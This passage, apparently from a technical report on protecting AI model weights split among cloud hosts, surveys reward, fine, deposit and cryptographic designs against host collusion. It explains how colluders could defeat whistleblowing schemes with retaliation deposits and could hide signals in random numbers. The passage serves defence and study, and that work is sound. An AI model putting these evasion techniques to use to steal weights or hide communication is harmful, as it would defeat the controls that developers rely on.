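The reward that persuades a real colluder to confess at p = 5% can therefore tempt an honest host that is at least 95% sure of reporting first. Against an equally alert partner, the host would have an even chance of reporting first, and the trick would lose money at every reward in the table. The victim is more likely to be a host that hasn't understood the contract, or one where a few employees act without telling the lawyers.

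Two hosts could also stage a collusion together and split the reward. Under Dong and colleagues' figures, two clouds that did this would lose $210 between them instead of earning $80. In general, a pair can't make money from the reward alone if the reward is no larger than what the accused host loses. A host worth $1 billion can lose at most that much, so a reward of $1.55 billion would leave the pair at least $0.55 billion ahead, before counting any copies they kept. Limiting the reward to the money taken from the accused host would prevent this.

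Refusing to reward whoever started the collusion would discourage a host from luring its partner into it, but each host would blame the other for starting it. US leniency policy has a similar exclusion for ringleaders. When Bigoni and colleagues tested such an exclusion, deterrence stayed the same but prices rose, a result they describe as very preliminary.

*Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that companies colluding on several products may form "sacrificial cartels" in the less valuable ones and confess to those, to reduce the risk of conviction in the more valuable ones. Two hosts that hold shares of several models could likewise pool their shares of both an outdated model and the current one, then have one host report only the theft of the outdated model. A developer could make this less attractive by tying the reward to the value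 of the stolen model and by granting immunity only for thefts that the reporter discloses.

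## Rewards for proving that a shared secret was rebuilt

The Traitor's contract catches colluding clouds through their false answers, but hosts that quietly pool their shares give only correct answers. The best evidence against these hosts is the ability to state the model's weights. No host should be able to do this alone, so one that can has probably pooled its share with someone else's. Several designs offer rewards for this kind of proof.

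### A race to report

*More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) develops such a design for private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one. The user sends a different disguised query to each of k servers and combines their answers. A single query reveals nothing about which entry the user wants, but servers can work it out by comparing their queries. Like passive pooling, this comparison leaves no trace in the service itself.

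In a guessing game that illustrates the remedy, a referee picks a random bit and splits it among k players so that they can recover it only by combining all k shares. The first player to guess the bit correctly wins $2, and each of the others loses $4. A player who guesses wrong also loses $4.

A player who guesses blindly loses $1 on average. If two players pool their pieces, both learn the bit and race to report it. If they are equally likely to be first, each still loses $1 on average, and with three equally matched players each loses $2. A fast player could still profit, but only with slower partners, who do better by refusing.

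Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, apply the same race to secret sharing. Their first-reporter rule pays a reward R to the first party that proves it knows something substantial about the secret. Every other party pays a fine F and loses its fee w. If each colluder gains G from the secret, one with an even chance of reporting first expects

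G + ½(w + R) − ½F

A party that refuses to collude simply earns w, so refusing is better if

½(F + w − R) > G

In the running example, G is $3 billion, and w can stand for the year's hosting profit of $1 billion. Without a reward, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. A reward of $1 billion raises that threshold to $6 billion, because each colluder has an even chance of collecting it. The developer therefore needs no reward for hosts that could collude only once, because after they have pooled their shares, each will report just to escape the fine.

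### Why many servers help

A reward becomes necessary when the same servers can collude again and again, because a server that reports its partners may lose their cooperation in future. Gong, Henry and colleagues reduce this loss by having each user pick k servers at random from a large pool. If k is 2 and the pool has N servers, the chance that a server's next partner is the one it reported is only 1/(N − 1). The reward then has to exceed

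δ / (1 − δ) · G / (N − 1)

In the paper's example, each secret is worth 100, δ is 0.99 and the pool has 10,000 servers. A reward of about 0.99 is then enough, with a fee of 1 per server and a fine of 200. With only three servers in the pool, the same formula gives a reward of 4,950.

The reward must also stay below the fees the user pays to the accused servers. Otherwise, a dishonest user could profit by telling one server which entry they wanted, letting that server accuse the others, and sharing the reward.

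These two limits are hard to satisfy together when the secret is a model's weights. Suppose a developer releases a model every year and gives shares to two hosts drawn at random from a pool. With the running example's figures, the reward would have to exceed $13.5 billion for a pool of three hosts and $3 billion for a pool of ten, yet stay below the one accused host's $1 billion fee. A reward can meet both conditions only if the pool has at least 29 hosts. Thousands of computers on a public blockchain could answer queries, but far fewer companies could run a frontier model.

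For small pools, Gong, Henry and colleagues suggest replacing all the servers at set times. The servers then know when their last chance to collude will come. Cooperation between them breaks down at that point and, because they expect this, at each earlier chance too. The drawback for an AI developer is that a known end date also removes the future hosting profit that helps keep hosts honest.

Random selection also helps against hosts that trust each other completely and would never report their collusion. If two of ten hosts are chosen at random for each release, a particular pair would receive the shares together in one release out of 45, on average.

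A server might also wait until it has left the service to sell the information it holds. Gong, Henry and colleagues propose holding its deposit until a protection period has passed. In the running example, a stolen copy earns 94% of its total value in the first year, so a developer could return a departing host's deposit after about a year.

### How an innocent host can pay the fine

The first-reporter rule relies on rational parties racing to report, so every group that could rebuild the secret must include at least two of them. It therefore works with up to k − 2 Byzantine parties. If k − 1 of the colluders are Byzantine, the one rational colluder can wait as long as it likes before reporting and still collect the reward.

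The rule then fines everyone else, including up to n − k parties that took no part.

| Sharing | Byzantine hosts the rule tolerates | Innocent hosts that may pay the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose host B in the running example is Byzantine and sends its share to A. A rebuilds the model, reports the collusion and keeps a copy. With a reward of $1 billion, A gains $4 billion at no risk, while B and C each pay more than $6 billion, even though C did nothing wrong. A host that foresaw this outcome might refuse to join the arrangement.

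The confusion between B and C also weakens deterrence. In the running example, a host proved to be a thief would lose $29 billion, far more than the fine the rule requires. But A's report doesn't prove that B is a thief, since C could just as well have been the partner. Courts and customers might hesitate to punish either, so most of the fine, more than $5 billion per host, would have to come from deposits.

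No cleverer rule can fix this in 2-of-3 sharing. Suppose A colludes with either B or C. In both cases A knows the weights and the other two hosts say nothing, so a judge who sees only A's proof can't tell which of them colluded. A rule that never fines an innocent host therefore can't fine B or C, since either could be innocent. It could fine only A, but then A wouldn't report. Gong, Kate and colleagues prove the same for every k-of-n arrangement with k below n, because the hosts are interchangeable. Their proof assumes that the judge has no other evidence, such as messages or witnesses.

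### Sharing patterns that identify the guilty

Gong, Kate and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing which groups can rebuild the secret. They call a pattern of groups trackable if knowing a certain number of a group's members is enough to identify the whole group. In their seven-party example, only seven groups of three, or larger groups that contain one of them, can rebuild the secret. The seven groups are 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-7, 3-5-7, 2-5-6 and 3-4-6.

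Any two parties appear together in exactly one of these groups. If 1 and 4 report a collusion, the third member must be 5, so 5 pays the fine and the four parties outside the group are safe. A colluder that expects to be the slowest to report therefore has a reason to stay out, and the group can't rebuild the secret without that member.

A rule that always acted on the first two reports could convict an innocent party when two groups colluded at about the same time. The full rule therefore lets further reports correct the result. If parties 1, 3, 4 and 5 all report, then 1, 4 and 5 form a complete group but party 3 does not belong to one, so party 3 pays the fine. This gives a colluder from another group a reason not to confuse the evidence by reporting.

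The pattern protects innocent parties even if two of the seven are Byzantine, but it deters collusion only if none are. It also makes the service easier to stop. In ordinary 3-of-7 sharing, the service stops only if at least five parties are absent. Here it stops if just parties 1, 2 and 3 are absent, because every group contains at least one of them. But this also means that parties 4, 5, 6 and 7 can't rebuild the secret by pooling their shares.

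A developer could apply the idea with only four hosts. It would split the weights once between A and B, and again, with fresh random numbers, between C and D. If A proved that it knew the weights, the proof would implicate B. Only two of the six possible pairs could rebuild the model, but the service would stop if one host in each pair were unavailable. Splitting the weights between two hosts also suits existing two-party methods for computing on shares. The seven-party pattern may be harder to use, because Gong, Kate and colleagues designed it for storing and rebuilding a secret and don't show how to run a model on it.

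### Making the rebuilding produce evidence

In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) look for evidence in the rebuilding of the secret. They explain that a partner's share isn't reliable proof. Even if the dealer signs each share, colluders can remove the signatures before exchanging shares. Colluders can also put their shares into a secure multi-party computation that outputs only the secret, so neither sees the other's share.

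In their scheme, rebuilding the secret requires work that is fast on one machine but slow when several parties do it as a joint computation. The work is evaluating a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The practical way to find an unknown input is to try one candidate after another. The version that requires all the parties to take part works as follows.

1. Each party picks a random number, and the dealer picks a short random code.
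2. They jointly compute the fingerprint of the combined numbers and the code, without revealing their inputs. A judge, such as a smart contract, stores the fingerprint.
3. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key derived from the code and gives the encrypted version to the parties.
4. To rebuild the secret, the parties send their numbers to one of them, which tries every possible code until the fingerprint matches. The code then unlocks the secret.

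The party that did the search now knows the combined number and the code, and can show them to the judge, who checks them with a single hash. It could have got the combined number only with the help of every other party. An honest party is safe from a false accusation because its own random number is part of the combination, and even the dealer and all the other parties together have practically no chance of guessing that number.

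The full scheme uses many codes, so colluders can't avoid the search with one lucky guess. On average, the search takes at least eight times as many hashes as the colluders are assumed able to compute together in the time available. The version for k-of-n sharing sets up a separate instance for each pair of parties, so a report can identify a particular partner. This isn't possible under the first-reporter rule in 2-of-3 sharing.

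The main objection is that colluders may have other tools. Gong, Kate and colleagues mention rented cloud computers that work on encrypted data. Dziembowski and colleagues' approach assumes that trusted hardware is too slow for the hashing, which is doubtful for cloud companies because sealed areas on current chips can run AI models at almost full speed. Two hosts could run the search on such a chip and release only the weights, leaving neither with evidence against the other.

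A more basic difficulty for a hosted model is that the scheme treats any unauthorised joint computation on the secret as an attack, but hosts have to compute on shares of the weights to serve users. A developer could use the scheme to protect an encrypted backup that nobody runs, but the shares that hosts use every day would be ordinary ones, which the hosts could pool without any search.

Two related designs rely on other kinds of evidence. Traceable secret sharing can identify at least one colluder if investigators get access to a program the colluders built to rebuild the secret. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that keeps messages locked until a set condition is met. If agents unlock a message early, a whistleblower among them can take the others' deposits.

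### Proving knowledge of a model's weights

To use a first-reporter rule, the developer has to decide what a host must prove. Gong, Kate and colleagues accept any fact about the secret that a party would be unlikely to guess in one attempt. A wrong report carries the same fine as collusion. With a fine of $6 billion and a reward of $1 billion, even a guess with a 50% chance of success would lose money on average. A Byzantine host might still guess in order to harm the others, so the developer would need a test that is much harder to pass by guessing.

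Such a test is easy to design for model weights. Most weights are close to zero, so a host might guess one by luck, but the developer could ask for 100 chosen at random. If a host had a 10% chance of guessing each one, its chance of guessing all 100 would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The developer would have to avoid weights copied unchanged from an earlier public model.

The developer has the original weights and could itself check the answers in a report, but it might deny a true report to avoid paying the reward. To prevent this, it could hand out the shares along with a public cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof could later show whether a report matched the commitment, while keeping the weights secret from the judge and the other hosts.

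It is harder to establish where the reporter got the weights. A thief could have stolen the complete model from the developer and given it to host A, whose proof would then look the same as if A had colluded with B. The developer could also give A the weights to frame the other hosts. Gong, Kate and colleagues discourage such framing by making the dealer (here, the developer) pay more in fees than the reward is worth. The fees would not be enough if the developer also received the fines, so the fines would have to go elsewhere.

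Both designs by Gong and her co-authors use decoys to expose parties that already knew the secret. The dealer shares random secrets alongside the real one and shuffles them, so a party with inside knowledge can't be sure which shares belong to the real secret. This is unlikely to work for hosted models, because the hosts run the real model all day and know which shares belong to it.

Small changes to a stolen copy don't protect the colluders from each other. Rounding the weights or training the model further may disguise it from outsiders, but a host that rebuilt the original can keep the exact weights and report those. Even a rounded copy contains far more information than anyone could guess, so the test could allow for small differences.

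Colluders could escape the test by having a trusted chip rebuild the model, retrain it and release only the new version, so that none of them ever sees the original. In principle, the retrained weights are still information about the secret, because they were computed from it. But to prove the connection, a reporter would have to show that a very long training run on the original produces exactly those weights. Gong, Henry and colleagues prefer evidence that takes little computing to check, and acknowledge that heavy computations can be impractical to verify. A model trained only on the original's answers would be even harder to use as proof, because a company could have made one without holding any shares of the weights.

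Hidden marks in the weights could provide evidence from outside the group. *ZK-Trace* (2026) describes a system for organisations that train a model together, which gives each participant a copy with its own mark. In tests with 10 and 40 participants, the system identified the source of every copy leaked by a single participant. When colluders averaged their copies to blur the marks, its success rate under the stricter of two accusation thresholds fell to 50–65% for three colluders and 5–10% for five. The method doesn't carry over directly to shares, because every group of hosts rebuilds the same weights. A mark could show that a model on the market came from the hosted version, but not which hosts had pooled their shares.

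Even a perfect proof comes too late to keep the model secret. When servers collude in private information retrieval, the user loses the secrecy of one query and can send the next to other servers, but a developer can't withdraw weights that hosts have already copied. The fine therefore has to cover the copy's value over its whole useful life, in line with Lin and colleagues' rule for leaks that stay useful.

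## Whistleblowing against colluders who punish defectors

A reward for reporting works only if a host that has pooled its share still wants to claim the reward. Two hosts that know the rules can agree in advance on a penalty for reporting that exceeds the reward. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) analyse this practice in *Breaking Omertà*. They call it smart collusion, because the agreement could be a smart contract, and compare it to the Mafia's code of silence.

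The Colluder's contract of Dong, Wang and colleagues let a cloud send the agreed false answer and still report the collusion without penalty. Smart colluders punish reporting itself. In the simplest version, each pays a retaliation deposit into a contract that destroys all the deposits if anyone reports.

### Three games and who commits first

Kelkar and colleagues start with the case in which all n hosts must take part (k = n). In the base game, every host chooses whether to collude. If all do, each gains G, and if any host refuses, nobody gains anything. Universal collusion is a Nash equilibrium and also the best outcome for the hosts.

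The whistleblowing game adds a second stage. Before anyone colludes, the developer announces a reporting scheme and collects a deposit D from every host. If the hosts collude anyway, those that hold a proof of it decide whether to report. Reports are simultaneous and anonymous, so the scheme can base its rewards and fines only on the number of reports. It can't pay out more than it takes from the deposits.

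In the retaliation game, the hosts also agree on a contract of their own, after the developer has announced and committed to its scheme but before they collude. They can therefore design their contract around the developer's rules. The contract can transfer money between colluders based on the number of reports, which is public.

Kelkar and colleagues look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the hosts' choices must form a Nash equilibrium at each stage they reach. Working backwards, they first look for reporting choices that no host would change alone, then check whether every host ends up with at least zero, the payoff from refusing to collude. The developer's scheme succeeds if no plan to collude passes both tests.

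### A case with two hosts

Suppose hosts A and B can rebuild the model together and would gain $3 billion each, with no other risk of exposure. Each has deposited $4 billion with the developer. Under the scheme that Kelkar and colleagues propose, a single report earns the reporter both deposits, or $8 billion. If two or more reports arrive, both hosts lose their deposits and nobody gets a reward. A reporter keeps its gain from the theft. The table lists A's total profit first and leaves out tiny amounts that break ties.

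| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | $3 billion, $3 billion | −$1 billion, $7 billion |
| A reports | $7 billion, −$1 billion | −$1 billion, −$1 billion |

Mutual silence is unstable because either host could raise its profit from $3 billion to $7 billion by reporting. In every other outcome, at least one host loses $1 billion. That host would have done better to refuse at the start, so the collusion never forms.

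If each host pays a retaliation deposit of $X billion into a contract that destroys both deposits after any report, a host that reports alone earns $(7 − X) billion, compared with $3 billion for staying silent. At X = 4, reporting alone earns no more than silence, so both hosts can safely collude.

The colluders can also plan the report themselves, which is cheaper. Suppose they agree that A will report and that their contract will then transfer $1 billion from A's retaliation deposit to B. A ends up with $6 billion. B gains $3 billion from the model, loses its $4 billion deposit and receives $1 billion, so it breaks even. A slightly larger transfer would give B a profit. The developer learns of the theft, but the colluders get the $8 billion in fines back as the reward.

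### Why a large enough retaliation deposit always works

By the same reasoning, colluders can defeat any reporting scheme. At best, a reporter collects the deposits of all n hosts, D each, including its own, so its net gain is at most (n − 1)D. If the colluders' contract destroys that much of each member's money after a report, nobody can profit from reporting. A developer can respond by raising D, but the colluders can then raise their own deposits.

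Anonymous reports don't change this, because the contract can punish everyone without identifying the reporter. Proof of every colluder's identity doesn't help either. When k = n, the developer already knows all the hosts took part, and the retaliation still works.

Anonymity would protect a whistleblower especially little when there are only two colluders, since the host that didn't report would know that its partner did. The developer could add its own money to the reward, forcing the colluders to raise their retaliation deposits by the same amount. But a reward larger than the colluders' fines would again make staged thefts profitable.

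### How much retaliation a deposit can withstand

The planned report explains the positive result of Kelkar and colleagues. When one colluder reports, each of the other n − 1 has gained G and lost D. To keep them willing, the reporter must pay each of them D − G, or

(n − 1)(D − G)

in total. The colluders' contract can force it to pay only up to the size of its retaliation deposit. If that deposit is smaller, the reporter keeps too much of the reward, somebody else ends up with a loss, and that host stays out from the beginning. The scheme therefore withstands every retaliation deposit up to this amount per host.

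The paper's introduction gives the protection as roughly (k − 1)D, which is accurate only when D is much larger than G. In the two-host case, the exact formula gives $1 billion, while the rough one gives $4 billion. The advantage over the colluders grows with their number. With 1,000 parties, adding $1,000 to each deposit above the level of G forces every colluder to put up about $1 million.

Kelkar and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If only one colluder holds a proof, a retaliation deposit of (n − 1)(D − G) defeats every scheme with deposits of D. If several colluders hold proofs, they prove this only for schemes whose reporting stage has a stable outcome that leaves the colluders better off as a group. Whether another kind of scheme could do better remains open.

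The result holds under several changes to the model, including one in which reports reveal the reporter's name. However, the scheme costs the developer more if the colluders can set up a shared account that reports automatically and divides the reward, so that no member can take it all. To withstand the same retaliation deposits, the scheme must then use nG / (n − 1) instead of G to calculate D. With two hosts, this doubles the part of the deposit that covers the gain, from $3 billion to $6 billion.

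### When only k of the n hosts collude

With k-of-n sharing, k replaces n in the formula, so the scheme withstands retaliation deposits of up to (k − 1)(D − G). The general impossibility result still uses n, because a reward could draw on all n deposits, including those of honest hosts.

To withstand a retaliation deposit of X, the developer needs each host to deposit at least G + X / (k − 1). The table compares 2-of-3 with 10-of-15 sharing. In the middle column, ten colluders divide the running example's $6 billion. In the last column, each of the ten gets a copy worth $3 billion for uses that don't overlap.

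| Retaliation deposit per colluder | D in 2-of-3 sharing | D in 10-of-15, dividing $6 billion | D in 10-of-15, each copy worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $1 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $10 billion | $13.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $53.0 billion | $6.2 billion | $8.6 billion |

Each extra dollar of retaliation requires an extra dollar of deposit from each host when there are two colluders, but only 11 cents when there are ten. The total deposit can still be larger with more hosts. Against retaliation deposits of $10 billion, three hosts would have to deposit $39 billion in total, while fifteen would need about $26 billion in the middle column and $62 billion in the last.

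The developer's side must also bear the cost permanently. At the yearly discount factor of 0.9, money that earns no interest loses a tenth of its value each year it is locked up. A deposit of $13 billion would cost a host $1.3 billion a year, more than the $1 billion it earns from hosting. Borrowing wouldn't avoid this because, as Kelkar and colleagues point out, a loan without full security only moves the risk to the lender, who would have little reason to accept it.

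### The effect of losses outside the contract

In the model, a report costs the colluders only their deposits. In the running example, a cloud company identified as a thief would also lose $29 billion. A couldn't compensate B for that loss out of an $8 billion reward, so the planned report would be useless to them and they would have to prevent reports altogether.

At p = 5%, silence leaves each colluder with an expected $1.55 billion from the theft. With D = $4 billion and full immunity, a reporter that surrendered its copy would make $4 billion from the deposits. A retaliation deposit of $2.45 billion would be enough to keep it silent, or $5.45 billion if it could secretly keep its copy. Both amounts are well above the $1 billion that the bound gives for two hosts, so serious penalties outside the contract make the developer's deposits more effective, but only if the evidence identifies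 B. An ordinary proof in 2-of-3 sharing doesn't.

### Whether large companies could use a retaliation deposit

The largest cloud companies could raise several billion dollars, but they would struggle to hide where it went. A listed company's auditors would ask what the money was for and when it would come back. An ordinary escrow agreement, in which a third party holds the money, would be unreliable because no court would enforce it. A blockchain contract would not need a court, but anyone could see that it held billions of dollars and monitored the developer's reporting scheme.

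This trail matters because the hosts' margin is thin. If setting up the contract raised the exposure probability from 5% to 10.4%, collusion would no longer pay, even if the retaliation worked perfectly. The deposit would also be at risk from mistakes. A Byzantine partner might report regardless of its own losses. With a 5% chance of this, a $4 billion deposit would add $0.2 billion to each host's expected loss.

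A retaliation deposit deters reporting only while it is locked, which also makes the contract harder to use. Kelkar and colleagues find one setting in which retaliation fails completely. Permanent servers provide a public service, such as signing documents, and could collude with a temporary customer to serve it off the record. The servers accept having their own deposits locked indefinitely as a cost of doing business, but the customer could wait until it got its retaliation deposit back and then report them. To prevent this, the servers would have to hold the customer's deposit forever, which few customers would accept.

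Hosts are all long-term parties, so this result doesn't fully apply to them. However, a developer could keep its reward open for years after a contract ended, and colluders would have to keep their retaliation deposits locked for just as long. Locking up $4 billion for five years costs about $1.6 billion at the same discount factor, slightly more than the expected gain from the theft at p = 5%. But honest hosts' deposits would also have to stay locked for those years.

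### Threats that need no contract

Two large companies may already have enough power over each other to deter whistleblowing. Suppose A and B have legitimate business together that earns each of them $0.45 billion a year. At δ = 0.9, the future profit from it is worth about $4 billion to each, as much as the retaliation deposit in the example. Neither has to lock up money or explain a deposit to an auditor. The threat to end this business is also believable, because a company would probably stop working with a partner that had just exposed it as a thief.

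Other threats are harder to believe. A contract that destroys everyone's money is a weak threat if a colluder has to trigger it, because that colluder would lose its own deposit. Kelkar and colleagues show that a better-designed contract solves this by paying somebody to carry out the punishment. Nobody is paid to carry out an informal threat. B might threaten to start a price war if A reports, but a price war would also hurt B when it was already facing large penalties.

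Knowledge of other crimes may be the most dangerous substitute. Suppose A and B had earlier stolen a different model. If A reports the current theft, B could retaliate by revealing the earlier one. A's immunity might not cover the earlier theft, so A could lose the full $29 billion. B would have little left to lose and might hope for leniency. A developer can weaken this threat by offering immunity for every theft that the reporter discloses, but only for thefts of its own models.

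Colluders might also trust each other. Gong (2025), who co-wrote two of the three designs she compares in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, calls a retaliation contract weaker than a coalition whose members would never harm one another. Against such a coalition, payments can only limit how many members join, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. Copies of a model that serve separate uses don't lose value this way. According to an abstract published by IACR (2025), an association of cryptographers, secret sharing with snitching also works only if there is no large coalition of parties that trust one another.

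Gong also notes that Kelkar and colleagues' model includes only rational parties, while the other two designs allow for some malicious ones. Large companies with long-standing links may therefore not need a retaliation contract, and small hosts that barely know each other may be unable to pay for one.

### Estimating the gain

Every bound above depends on knowing G. If a developer estimates G at $3 billion and sets D at $4 billion, but a copy is really worth $5 billion to each host, the deposits deter nobody, because each colluder gains $5 billion and can lose at most $4 billion to the scheme, whatever anyone reports. The impossibility result, however, holds even when the developer knows G exactly.

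Kelkar and colleagues discuss several services where the gain from collusion can be estimated. If a committee holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet worth W, k members who steal the funds gain W / k each. For a blockchain, the gain is at most the value of everything stored on it. Where a committee decrypts transactions, the amounts traders have paid for favourable treatment show roughly what early access is worth.

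Sometimes only the customer knows how much it would lose if the committee colluded. For example, a casino that buys random numbers from a committee knows how much it would lose if somebody learned them early. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that such a customer pay a premium to insure an amount W of its choice. The committee deposits more money, and if collusion is proven, the customer receives W before the reporter gets its reward.

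They also describe services where estimation fails. A committee acting as a notary might sign two conflicting documents, and the profit from that could be arbitrarily large. The customer may not know the profit either. They think a good reporting scheme may be impossible if the value of a secret can change suddenly. The committee can cover small changes, such as a 20% rise in the price of Bitcoin, by holding a larger deposit.

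Model weights fall between these cases. A developer can set a rough limit on what a stolen copy is worth commercially, because better models soon compete with it. The earlier estimate of $2 billion to $6 billion per host suggests planning for the upper end, but there are no past sales to check it against. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the problem is closer to the notary's. A state might pay far more than any company, and the value could jump if someone discovered after release that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks.

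Insurance works poorly for model weights. A thief who empties a wallet gains what its owner loses, but hosts that use a model only for their own research may gain billions while costing the developer little, so G can't be inferred from the developer's loss. The developer also knows its own weights, which resembles a case that Kelkar and colleagues leave unsolved, where a wallet's owner keeps a copy of the key. The owner can give the key to one committee member, let that member report a theft that never happened, and split the proceeds.

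The paper argues that a customer and her accomplices can't profit together from insurance fraud, because the accomplices' fines pay for the insurance. This doesn't hold if honest hosts are fined too. Under the paper's formula, insuring $6 billion in the 2-of-3 example raises each deposit from $4 billion to $5 billion. If the developer plotted with A and B, a report would bring the three of them $6 billion in insurance and $8 billion in reward. A and B would lose $10 billion in deposits, so the group would gain $4 billion, all of it from C. Paying the fines to an outside party instead would remove the developer's motive but leave the developer uninsured.

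## Protocols that close hidden channels between parties

Rewards, fines and deposits are meant to make collusion unprofitable for hosts that can talk to each other freely. Some cryptographers have instead tried to stop the parties from talking. Their work began with card games, where two players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large advantage over the other players.

Players can replace the dealer with secure multi-party computation, but the usual security proofs don't cover collusion through hidden channels. These proofs model all dishonest parties as controlled by a single adversary, which means those parties share everything they know from the start. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) gave the first general solution.

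### Signals hidden in random numbers

Steganography means hiding a message inside another one that looks innocent. In an example from Lepinski and colleagues, a photographer in a censored country sends a 0 or a 1 through the colour of one particular hair in a portrait. Encrypted messages are a better hiding place because they depend on random numbers that the sender chooses, and nobody else can check how the sender chose them. Without the randomness, encrypting the same card twice would give the same result, and an observer could recognise the card when it came up again.

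Suppose a player wants to tell an accomplice which of the 52 cards it holds. Six bits are enough, since they have 64 possible values. The player encrypts its next legitimate message repeatedly, with new random numbers each time, until the last six bits of the result encode the card. The result is a valid message that looks like any other, and finding it takes 64 attempts on average.

Secure protocols need randomness, and randomness leaves room for signals that nobody can detect. Lepinski and colleagues therefore try to make the signals impossible to send. They call a protocol collusion-free if dishonest players gain no more from it than they would if each could communicate only with a trusted dealer. The definition still allows players to agree on a strategy beforehand, signal through the game's own moves, such as the size of a bet, and share what they learned afterwards.

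### Sealed envelopes and forced messages

The protocol by Lepinski and colleagues has two phases. In the first, before anyone has received a card, the players generate and fix all the random numbers they will need. They can hide signals in the messages they send during this phase, but they don't yet know anything worth telling. In the second phase they play the game, and at each point the others will accept only one message from a player. Each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the player computed it from the fixed random numbers. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs contain new random numbers, which could also hide signals, so the protocol uses a type that allows only one valid proof per statement. If a player sends any other message or proof, the honest players stop the game.

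This works only if a player's accomplice doesn't know the secret key behind the player's proofs, because anyone with the key can read information out of the proofs. The players therefore need physical envelopes. At the end of the first phase, each player writes a random string for every other player, seals it in an envelope and puts it on the table. Nobody may open an envelope until all of them are on the table. A player's key depends on the strings it receives, at least one of which comes from an honest player. The player's accomplice can't have learned that string in advance, and the player now has no way to pass it on.

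Lepinski and colleagues use a small game to prove that public messages alone are not enough to close hidden channels. A dealer privately shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. If the players sit in separate cages and player 1 always guesses correctly, its guess contains no information about the second card, so player 2 is right only half the time. But if a protocol uses only public messages, players 1 and 2 can agree on their random numbers beforehand. Player 2 can then work out everything player 1 sees, so both can guess correctly every time.

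Even with envelopes, the method works only for finite games in which all players see every move. In a variant of poker where the others learn how many cards a player swaps but not which ones, no collusion-free protocol exists with only envelopes and public messages. Players can still signal each other by winking, coughing or timing their messages.

Hosts that run a model have no bets or bluffs to choose, so once the random numbers are fixed, the shares and the user's prompt could determine every message. The main obstacle is the extra computation and communication, because each message would need a proof and the hosts would have to send it to everyone. Even without this, computing on shares is far too slow for frontier models.

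### A mediator that re-randomises messages

Physical envelopes are hard to use when the companies are in different cities. In *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) note that someone would also have to control the marks on the envelopes, the timing of every delivery and even the temperature of the paper. They propose a digital alternative in which the parties have no direct links. All messages pass through a mediator, which adds its own random numbers to mask any hidden signal.

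The simplest example is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed bid. The sender locks its bid with a random number and gives the result to the mediator. The mediator locks that result again with a new random number, which removes any pattern the sender chose, and passes it to the receiver. To open the bid, the sender reveals it to the mediator, which passes on only the bid and a proof that it matches what the receiver already holds.

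The mediator in this version learns the bid, but the 2008 paper also outlines a longer version that hides it from the mediator. If the mediator in the longer version is dishonest, the parties can collude through it, but it still can't read or falsify an honest party's data.

A party can also signal by dropping out. If a protocol has 1,000 rounds, the choice of when to stop conveys about 10 bits. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduces this to one bit and extends the method from commitments and proofs to any computation. For every message of an ordinary protocol, the sender and the mediator run a small secure computation that reveals the message only to the mediator. The mediator then sends each other party a separately locked copy. If a party drops out, the mediator sends a locked dummy message instead. The others learn only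 at the end that somebody stopped, and they never learn who or when.

Alwen and colleagues describe a real counterpart to this arrangement, an auction held by an Israeli health fund. Bidders from insurance companies sat in separate rooms after a search for phones, and an auctioneer walked from room to room collecting bids. A server could have replaced the auctioneer, but the search and the separate rooms would still have been needed.

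For hosted weights, the developer could be the mediator. It already knows the weights, so it would learn nothing new, and it has a strong interest in preventing collusion. But it would have to take part in every step of the computation, and the service would stop whenever the developer's machines did. A developer with enough computers for this might find it easier to run the model itself.

### Protocols that add no new means of colluding

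A collusion-free protocol can become unsafe if the parties have even a narrow channel outside it. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows this by adding a kind of locker to the mediator. One party may deposit a 256-bit message and receive a random 128-bit code, and anyone who gives the mediator the code gets the message. Without outside contact, the second party has practically no chance of guessing the code, so the protocol is still collusion-free. But if the first party can send the code by some other route, the second can retrieve all 256 bits. With a larger locker, the same code could retrieve terabytes.

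Collusion preservation, a stricter standard than collusion-freeness, assumes the parties may already have outside channels. If they can exchange c bits by other means, running the protocol must not let them exchange more than c bits, apart from what the task itself reveals. The standard also covers several protocols running at once, whereas a collusion-free protocol might leak information when combined with another.

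The envelope protocols protect against hidden signals only while an honest party is watching. In the fast method for three hosts, each host sends its masked subtotal directly to one neighbour. If a host and that neighbour are both dishonest, the third host never sees what passes between them.

The 2012 paper proves that a communication system must meet three conditions to support every task in this way. It must isolate the parties as strictly as the task requires, use its own random numbers, and be configurable for each task. Ordinary networks and public broadcasts do not meet all three conditions, but the paper's mediator does. If the mediator is dishonest, the parties still keep the usual protection for their data.

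*Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2022) replaces the mediator with public messages and hardware tokens, which are small tamper-resistant devices. *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms* (Lu, 2022) describes how the tokens work. They all contain the same secret keys, which their owners can't read. Each party enters its input into its token, which encrypts and signs the input using random numbers derived from the keys. One party, the leader, collects the encrypted inputs. The leader's token decrypts them, computes the result and encrypts each party's output, and the leader then broadcasts the encrypted outputs. The protocol takes only two rounds of messages.

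A token runs each session only once. Otherwise, a party could rerun it with different inputs until the encrypted result happened to contain a signal.

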